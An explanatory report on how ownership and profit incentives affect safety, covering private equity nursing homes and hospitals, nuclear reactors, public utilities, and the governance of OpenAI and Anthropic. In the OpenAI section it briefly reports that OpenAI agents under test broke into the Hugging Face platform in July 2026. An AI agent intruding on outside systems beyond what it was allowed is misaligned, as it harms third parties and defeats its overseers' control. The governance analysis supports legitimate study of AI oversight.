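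Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, including 1,674 that private equity funds bought. They used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Most short-stay patients are recovering from a hospital procedure. About one in six of the patients studied died in the home or within 90 days of leaving it.

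The first analysis compared each home with its own past and with other homes in the same area. After a purchase, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the purchased homes also began to admit healthier patients, with less dementia and less need for help with daily tasks, so this comparison probably understates the harm.

To correct for the change in patients, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby home, with a third of patients going to the nearest one. Among patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived relatively far away, but the two groups were almost equally ill. If distance affects survival only through the choice of home, any difference in deaths between the groups must come from the 20% of patients whose choice depended on distance. A gap of 0.4 percentage points,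 for example, would mean that private equity ownership raised those patients' risk of death by two percentage points.

The full calculation gave an increase in patient mortality of about two percentage points, or 11%, in nursing homes owned by private equity. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The harm was uneven, and some patients may have done slightly better in a private equity home.

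Staff cuts probably explain only a small part of the increase in deaths. Hours of care from nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the bedside work, fell by about 3%. Based on earlier research on staffing, that would raise deaths by about a quarter of a percentage point, an eighth of the estimated increase. Either the new owners changed other things that matter more, or the estimated 11% increase in deaths is too high. There were other signs of harm, since patients reported more pain and became less mobile, and inspectors found more lapses in tasks such as storing drugs and disinfecting surfaces.

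Hours from registered nurses, the most highly trained group, rose by 10%. Medicare checks whether a home has enough registered nurses before paying, so the owners may have saved money on staff the regulator watched less closely. Hart and colleagues' model of private contractors predicts savings of this kind. But the managers may also have thought that registered nurses mattered most to patients.

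Some other studies are more favourable to private equity. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method for long-stay residents of five chains in Ohio and found little sign of worse care, although they did not look at deaths. Two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found that private equity homes did as well as others or better. The national study is stronger evidence on deaths because it is much larger and measures them directly. One limitation noted in the study is that funds choose which homes to buy. They favoured large urban homes with poor ratings, and a purchase might affect other homes differently.

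The study also leaves out nonprofit homes. It compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with another that has more debt, a shorter investment horizon and a stronger incentive to raise profits. It is therefore evidence that a stronger profit motive can harm patients, but it gives little evidence of how much safer patients would be in a nonprofit home.

### Falls and infections in hospitals

Some nonfatal injuries to hospital patients are easier to trace to poor routines than deaths are. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, counted complications that Medicare regards as preventable, such as falls and certain infections. They compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not, for up to three years before and after each purchase. The data covered about 4.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and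 2019.

Complications rose by 25% relative to the other hospitals. They had been rare, at about 18 per 10,000 stays, so the increase was roughly one more for every 2,200 stays. Falls rose by 27%. Infections from central lines, which are tubes in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer of them. Infections after surgery doubled, but too few patients had the relevant operations to rule out chance.

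The share of patients who died in these hospitals, however, fell slightly compared with the other hospitals, and the difference had disappeared 30 days after discharge. These hospitals were admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more people elsewhere, which could explain the temporary fall. Transferring a very sick patient removes a possible death from a hospital's figures without making the patient safer.

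Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals cut staff, as private equity firms have done elsewhere, but they did not measure staffing. They also warn that their comparison cannot prove causation, because funds may buy hospitals where care is already getting worse. The complications had not been rising faster at these hospitals before the purchases, which makes that explanation less likely.

Medicare already penalised hospitals for these complications. A hospital could not charge more for a stay because of them, and it could lose part of its payments if it had too many. The penalty may have been smaller than the savings from running the hospital more cheaply. It may also have been too delayed and uncertain to influence managers' decisions, since a manager who leaves a night shift one nurse short sees the saving that month and the penalty, if it comes at all, much later.

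### Reactors that earn nothing while they are shut

When utilities began selling their nuclear reactors, some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, usually high enough to cover their costs, whereas the buyers had to sell electricity at the market price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

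Hausman concluded that safety improved. The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In a 2011 version of the paper, she concluded more cautiously that safety had not deteriorated and had in some cases improved.

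Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which they could not distinguish from chance once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the feared decline in safety did not appear.

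Davis and Wolfram found that the reactors' output rose by about 10 percentage points of what they could produce at full power, and Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the increase with more years of data. A reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to malfunction, so even an unchanged number of malfunctions would have been a modest success.

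Hausman thinks the explanation is that a reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so its owner loses a large profit every day it is shut. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $40 on each after running costs. A 30-day shutdown costs the owner $28.8 million. A maintenance programme that costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 20% to 10% saves an average of $2.88 million a year, so the owner gains $880,000 from work that also makes the equipment safer for people living nearby.

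A regulated utility had less incentive to run the same programme. If the price rules passed nine-tenths of both the cost and the saving on to customers, the programme would earn the utility only $88,000 a year. The sellers were also investor-owned companies, so the sales changed how strongly the owner's profit depended on keeping the reactor running, not whether the owner had shareholders.

Some Indian states moved their coal-fired power stations out of large public utilities and into separate companies, which the states still owned. Unplanned outages at the stations fell by 25%, according to research cited in *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019). This is evidence about reliability, not safety, but it suggests that a public owner can also improve maintenance if it gives managers a clearer task and more independence.

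Shutdowns and fires are only a rough guide to the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. Good maintenance probably reduces that risk as well as shutdowns and fires. But a higher flood wall might prevent one meltdown in several thousand years and no ordinary shutdowns, so the daily income from the reactor gives the owner almost no reason to build it. Liability may not give the owner a reason either. The economist Anthony Heyes writes that in the United States the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed operators' liability for accident damage beyond the site.

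### Public plants that break the rules more often

Removing the profit motive does not guarantee better protection. Konisky and Teodoro compared government-owned and private facilities in the United States, using records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

| Type of breach | How much more common at government-owned facilities |
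|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | 9% |
| Serious breach of air pollution rules | 20% |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% |
| Failure to test water, or to report the results properly | 29% |

The last row comes closest to measuring internal control. A utility may have unsafe water because its river is dirty, but a missed weekly sample is almost certainly management's fault. The largest gap is therefore in the measure that should depend most on the quality of supervision.

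No facility in the data changed owners, so it is hard to tell whether ownership caused the differences. Public facilities may serve poorer places or take on work that private firms avoid. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for local income, poverty and unemployment, and for features such as a utility's size and water source, but they could not control for everything. When they widened the air pollution comparison to all kinds of facility, the gap was no longer distinguishable from chance. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its figures contain several differences.

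Fewer than a third of American hospitals are for-profit, according to Gupta and colleagues, so many of the private hospitals in the comparison were probably nonprofits. The hospital results may therefore show a weakness of government ownership, but they can't show that shareholder-owned hospitals do better than nonprofits.

The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is weaker. Government-owned power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. But they were only 1% less likely to be sanctioned at all, and public water utilities were only 3% less likely to face formal action. Neither of these smaller gaps was distinguishable from chance.

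Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. TVA, the federal power company, resisted the Endangered Species Act while building the Tellico Dam. It lost in the courts, but Congress then exempted the dam. A private company can lobby too, but TVA was asking for help from the government that owned it.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatisation could be a solution in some cases, but that governments could also give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to obey the law. The reactor sales support some of his caution about privatisation, because the buyers faced a safety regulator that could close them down. The results of those sales might not apply to a town that sold its waterworks to a company and then failed to check the water.

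### When profit and safety coincide

In the three studies of changed ownership, the most important factor seems to be whether harm to others also costs the owner money soon after.

| Business | Who can see the harm? | What does the owner lose? | What happened after the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Inspectors see some of it, but families seldom act on their ratings | Very little, because Medicare pays by the day | More deaths |
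| Hospitals | Medicare counts many complications | Some Medicare payments | More complications, but no clear change in deaths after 30 days |
| Nuclear reactors | The regulator sees malfunctions, but nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe | All income from the reactor while it is shut | No decline in measured safety, and perhaps an improvement |

Nursing homes show how little a public rating can achieve by itself. The government publishes star ratings for every home. Ratings fell after private equity firms bought homes, yet admissions to those homes rose by about 3%. Patients often have to choose quickly, and many are too ill to compare homes. Competition may still help. Gandhi and colleagues found that private equity owners increased nursing staff where homes had many local competitors and reduced it where they had few, so someone may notice the difference, perhaps the hospitals that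 refer patients.

Medicare paid nursing homes a daily rate that did not depend on the quality of care, and it covered the whole bill for the first 20 days of a stay. A home that neglected a patient could therefore go on charging for the bed, unlike a reactor owner, who risked losing a month's sales by neglecting maintenance. After private equity firms bought homes, the homes brought in more money by extending stays that would otherwise have been very short. The fall in ratings came entirely from homes that got a larger share of their income from Medicare than the typical home did.

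Debt probably made the problem worse. After the purchases, the homes' interest payments more than tripled and their rent rose by about three-quarters, while their reported profits did not change. Staffing and ratings fell more at homes that already had more liabilities per bed. Money that goes to lenders and landlords can't be spent on nursing assistants, and a manager struggling to meet next month's payment has little left for spending that pays off slowly.

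Borrowing can also reduce what the owners stand to lose. The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to pay rent on them. The chain entered bankruptcy in 2018 because it could not pay its rent and interest. By then the sale of the buildings had probably returned much of the investors' money, so they had less to lose from the chain's troubles than an owner whose full investment was still at stake.

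Heavy debt usually comes with a new owner who wants higher profits and plans to sell within a few years, so these studies cannot show how much of the harm comes from the debt, the profit motive or the short horizon. Gupta and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a short horizon by checking whether older funds, which are under more pressure to return their investors' money, cut staff more. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It is therefore unclear whether a highly indebted owner with a long horizon would be nearly as harmful as one who plans to sell soon.

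Even where an accident would stop revenue, the owner's interest in safety depends heavily on the regulator. A reactor with a worn safety valve can keep generating electricity for months, and its owner loses income only if the valve fails or an inspector orders a shutdown. Hausman therefore doubts that her result would hold in a country with weaker safety rules. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit part of the American nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit that the industry sponsors to monitor reactors and press operators to reduce risk. The companies presumably support it because a serious accident at one reactor could lead the government to close the others.

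The prospect of lost income also protects people only while the owner expects to earn that income. If a reactor will close in two years, its owner would lose money on a repair that takes ten years to pay for itself, and Hausman warns that owners may then skip some repairs. A worn part is as dangerous to the neighbours as before, but they have to rely on an inspector to find it.

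## OpenAI: the profit cap and the nonprofit board

The private equity funds that bought nursing homes stood to gain from every extra dollar of profit. OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, tried to weaken that incentive by limiting what its investors could earn. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power the mission required, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, and a profit cap limited how much each investor could receive.

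### At most 100 times the investment

The board could dismiss the company's chief executive and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft became the largest investor and supplied most of the computing power, but it had no vote on the board. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, which the nonprofit reserved the right to govern.

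The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, but it has not published the details.

A profit cap can make investors more cautious because it reduces their gain from a successful gamble but not their loss from a failed one. Suppose the company can choose between a plan that is certain to return 100 times the investment and a riskier one that is equally likely to return 300 times or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble returns 150 times the investment on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it. With a cap of 100 times, the investor's average return from the gamble falls to 50 times, so the certain plan is better.

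| Plan | Average return to investors without a cap | Average return to investors with the cap | Average left for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 100-fold return | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even chance of 300-fold or nothing | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Certain 10-fold return | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Even chance of 30-fold or nothing | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Investors prefer an even chance of a 30-fold return to a certain 10-fold return, with or without the cap. More generally, if a gamble returns X times the investment with probability p and otherwise nothing, the cap has no effect when X is 100 or less. When X is higher, the cap reduces the gamble's value to investors from pX to 100p, which changes their choice only if the safe alternative returns between those two amounts.

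The cap has no effect on most decisions at a company. When OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a new investor could have made 100 times their money only if the company had reached $50 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Only a much lower cap could have mattered for late investors.

As the last column of the table shows, the nonprofit gets nothing from the certain 100-fold return and an average of 100 from the gamble. A board that wanted only to raise money for charity would therefore choose the gamble, even though its investors no longer want it. The cap works only if the board cares about something besides money.

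The cap also deals only with gambles on investors' returns. A financially safe plan may still be dangerous to the public, and the cap gives investors no reason to avoid it. Investors would have a financial reason to oppose a safety control until they reached their caps, because only then would its cost fall on the nonprofit instead.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The investors had no vote and almost no warning.

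Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

Many of those employees held units that entitled them to part of the company's capped profits, and an investment firm had been about to buy some of the units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the company fell apart, the units might be worth very little. But staff may also have signed because they trusted Altman more than directors who gave them little explanation, so the letter can't show how much the equity mattered.

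The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments. Oliver Hart, who co-wrote the paper on private prisons, and Luigi Zingales call this amoral drift, the slow erosion of a company's social mission by market pressure and lax law. *Artificial Intelligence* also asks whether AI companies have been solving the wrong problem by weakening their shareholders. The question is a good one for OpenAI, because shareholders' votes played no part in Altman's return. Employees could resign and a supplier could hire them, and no clause in the company's documents could prevent either.

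The board still had the legal right to refuse. It could have kept control of a company with few employees and an angry supplier, and a board that thought the company was about to do something catastrophic might have found that acceptable. So the directors' formal control allowed them to stop OpenAI but apparently not to run it under someone else.

The episode is weaker evidence of whether the board could have delayed a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety. Staff might have reacted differently to a three-month delay with a clear reason.

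### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped this plan after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls engagement and prompting by the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, which left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with some control and a much larger financial stake. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, describes most of the changes.

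| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the company's management | Over safety and security, and over who joins the company's board |
| If profit and mission conflict | Mission comes first | Mission comes first on safety and security only |
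| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |

The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about them. It would be hard to prove that a director who gave the public benefit very little weight had failed in this duty.

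Whether the Foundation gained financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The caps are secret, but if together they would have let investors take out $2 trillion, the old terms would have given the Foundation more once the company was worth over about $2.7 trillion. If OpenAI ends up worth $1 trillion, the old 2% stake would have been worth $20 billion, and the new 26% stake is worth $260 billion. At $20 trillion, the Foundation would have received at least $18 trillion under the old terms, against $5.2 trillion and some extra shares under the new ones. The restructuring therefore gave the Foundation far more money in most outcomes, but far less at the very high valuations for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

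The right to extra shares is a warrant that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when caution would better serve the public. A ninefold rise would bring no extra shares, so a delay likely to leave the price just short of the target could be very expensive for the Foundation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion.

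The Foundation now resembles the large shareholder in economic theory more than the old nonprofit did. It has a quarter of the gains and the power to appoint the board, so it has a strong reason to want controls that stop fraud or waste. Its incentives on safety are more mixed. If delaying a model lowered the company's value by $4 billion, the Foundation would lose about $1 billion, roughly what it planned in March 2026 to spend on charitable work over the following year. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but those who cared about medical research might still consider it a serious loss.

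The 20% limit that discourages foundation-owned companies in the United States doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because it isn't a private foundation for tax purposes.

### The powers in the memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's remaining powers and records the promises OpenAI made in return for the state agreeing not to object. It is about control and does not mention the cap or the size of the stake.

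The Foundation holds special Class N shares. As long as it keeps these shares, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, in most cases, issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

Ordinary shareholders can push back only by removing directors. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the others need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025, so at that point the two together could have blocked any removal. Selling new shares to raise money makes removals harder to block,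 but shareholders who remove a director still can't choose the replacement.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. This rule is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. On paper, it answers the objection that profit-seeking owners will refuse a control that costs them more than it saves them.

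How the rule applies depends on what counts as a safety decision. When OpenAI's board decides whether to release a model in June or September, it must ignore revenue if it treats the choice as a safety question, but may weigh revenue if it treats it as a commercial one. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of OpenAI's compliance, criticizes OpenAI for never publicly explaining how it distinguishes the two. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, could be classed as either.

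Even a director who followed the rule honestly could still favor a commercial decision for the sake of the mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and a director may sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead requires the revenue from releasing the model in June. The memorandum excludes the shareholders' interest in that revenue, but not this argument. It does commit the company to publishing the OpenAI Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. However, *Not For Private Gain* notes that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

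The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's, is meant to apply the rule. It oversees safety in the development and release of models, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.

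The arrangement fits Fama and Jensen's account of separating the management of decisions from their control. The company's managers propose a release and carry it out, while people who don't depend on the revenue approve or refuse it. The memorandum is most specific about release, but a model's dangers can appear earlier, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

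### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. At other times, its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

This is more than critics of the arrangement might have expected, but its significance is hard to judge because OpenAI has not said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or what changed as a result. Kolter's total would include both a one-week delay for a missing test report and a four-month delay over a dangerous ability. The lack of resistance could mean that the managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything very expensive.

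The committee also has to gather the information it needs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It had hired people to give away money, the first of them full-time in March 2026, but still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation.

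Taylor's answer can be defended as a description of who does the research. Under the memorandum, the Foundation is also entitled to use the company's staff and technology for free where it reasonably needs them, and if the company disagrees about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee may have a lot of help that outsiders can't see. But that help would come from the company it is checking, whereas a German bank's back office doesn't report to the head of lending.

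### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, and most of those directors also sit on the Foundation's board. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. If the company's board had ignored the mission, the duty to replace it would have fallen to nearly the same group of people.

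The memorandum's remedy is yearly training to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duty is to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may help a conscientious director who is unsure which role applies at a given meeting, but it gives a director who favours the company no reason to change.

OpenAI also promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research until 2021 and helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback. Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in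 any evaluation of models.

Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants an uncritical committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement and that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify from outside. His appointment gives the committee a member who can tell whether a safety test is any good, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

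Several directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* lists larger financial interests. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. Altman owns about $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion company with which OpenAI has discussed buying power. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

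None of this proves that OpenAI overpaid for anything, but companies require second signatures for cases like this. If the Cerebras contract were overpriced by 1%, OpenAI would lose $200 million, and the Foundation's share of that loss would be about $52 million. A director with a large enough holding in the supplier could gain from the same transaction. The memorandum requires a conflict-of-interest policy and a majority of independent directors, but the company's board decides who is independent. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the policy's details or confirmed who sat on its audit committee.

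### A case for the structure and a case against it

By Not For Private Gain's own count, OpenAI was complying, or presumably complying, with most of its promises. Christiano's appointment has since fulfilled another, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI argues that the Foundation, through its stake, is the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. In March 2026 OpenAI said that building powerful systems was only part of the Foundation's work, which also includes preparing for the problems they cause.

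OpenAI also says it has put safety ahead of competition. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI wrote in a November 2026 essay that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They call for shared standards so that careful labs don't fall behind. A pause that sets a company back is better evidence of caution than a mission statement. But this one came after the Hugging Face intrusion, when California was already investigating, and a company with ordinary shareholders might have paused too.

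Critics such as Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argue that the leading AI companies differ in structure but all settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, largely because they need so much capital. The two delays are at least small exceptions. Critics also note that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time of the restructuring, as *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports. However, that change was to the statement in the nonprofit's tax return. The memorandum defines the mission by the certificate of incorporation, which it required OpenAI to leave unchanged.

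The argument about capital seems stronger than the one about wording. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report drawing on American newspapers, says that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. It had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who cannot appoint directors can still decline to buy new shares. The board gave way in November 2023 to employees who could leave, and it is exposed to investors in much the same way when the company needs tens of billions of dollars every year.

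OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. In early December 2026 Brockman told staff that a listed company would face closer scrutiny of its business figures, and that most projects should aim for results within about six months. A safety control that prevents a rare disaster may show no result for decades. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

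OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year but sets no date for the first. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring.

### Who can take OpenAI to court

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for neglecting their interests, but OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, so in OpenAI's case one elected official acts for all of humanity. California's attorney general has a similar duty to protect charitable assets in that state.

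The attorneys general have authority over the company mostly through the Foundation. In principle, they could act if the Foundation's directors kept a company board that was undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The memorandum also gives them regular meetings, the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights. The notice doesn't give them a veto, but an attorney general who disliked a change would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation or prepare to go to court.

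The enforcers have their own interests. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its promises on safety and charitable assets. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends on a company for revenue may be slow to restrain it, much as regulators are sometimes lenient with public agencies. California still sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as well as the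 company.

Donors have had less success. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued Altman and the organisation for turning a charity into a business for private gain. Musk was not a typical donor, since he also owned a competing AI company and led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI in February 2025. The board rejected the bid, and because the nonprofit had no shareholders, Musk could not take his offer directly to them, as a bidder for an ordinary company could.

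*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in the spring of 2026. In May the court ruled that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The attorneys general had not decided that either, since they had only agreed not to object to the restructuring. But directors had to testify under oath at the trial, and without it the public might not know about the committee's two delays or the size of Altman's outside investments.

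## Anthropic's trust and the labs under founder or parent-company control

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had all worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Israel told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects some of its directors. It has no nonprofit above it with a duty to put the mission first. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

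### What the duty to balance requires

Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, its directors decide how to weigh this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

The safety control in the earlier example costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, leaving shareholders $5 million worse off and everyone else $45 million better off. A director who counts a dollar of harm to the public as worth w dollars of loss to shareholders will approve the control if 45w is more than 5, which means w must be above one-ninth. Two directors can therefore both balance the interests and reach opposite decisions, one approving the control with w at one-fifth and the other rejecting it with w at one-twentieth.

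OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the shareholders' $5 million when they decide a safety question, so they should approve the control. Balancing works better when a control costs far more than the harm it prevents, because it lets directors refuse a $1 billion control that prevents the same $50 million of harm. Directors who could consider only safety would have no obvious reason to refuse it, unless the money could prevent more harm elsewhere.

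The duty to balance is also hard to enforce. According to SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets*, shareholders can sue on a PBC's behalf if they think the board has failed to balance these interests, but they must own at least 2% of its stock. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%, so Anthropic's listing made suing much easier. At the offer price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

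But a shareholder can sue over too much caution as easily as over too little, and members of the public cannot bring this kind of suit unless they own enough shares. If directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, Delaware courts also accept the balance they strike, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it. In practice, PBC status mostly permits directors to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Twitter, whose directors had to choose between resisting Elon Musk and their duty to accept his high price. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors might have had to consider more than the price, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

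### One share for the founders and one for the trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. They sold for $83 each in the offering, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares, according to The Tech Portal. The company has five classes of shares, according to accounts of its securities filing by Financial Express and by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

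| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders personally | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F, a single share | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
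| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

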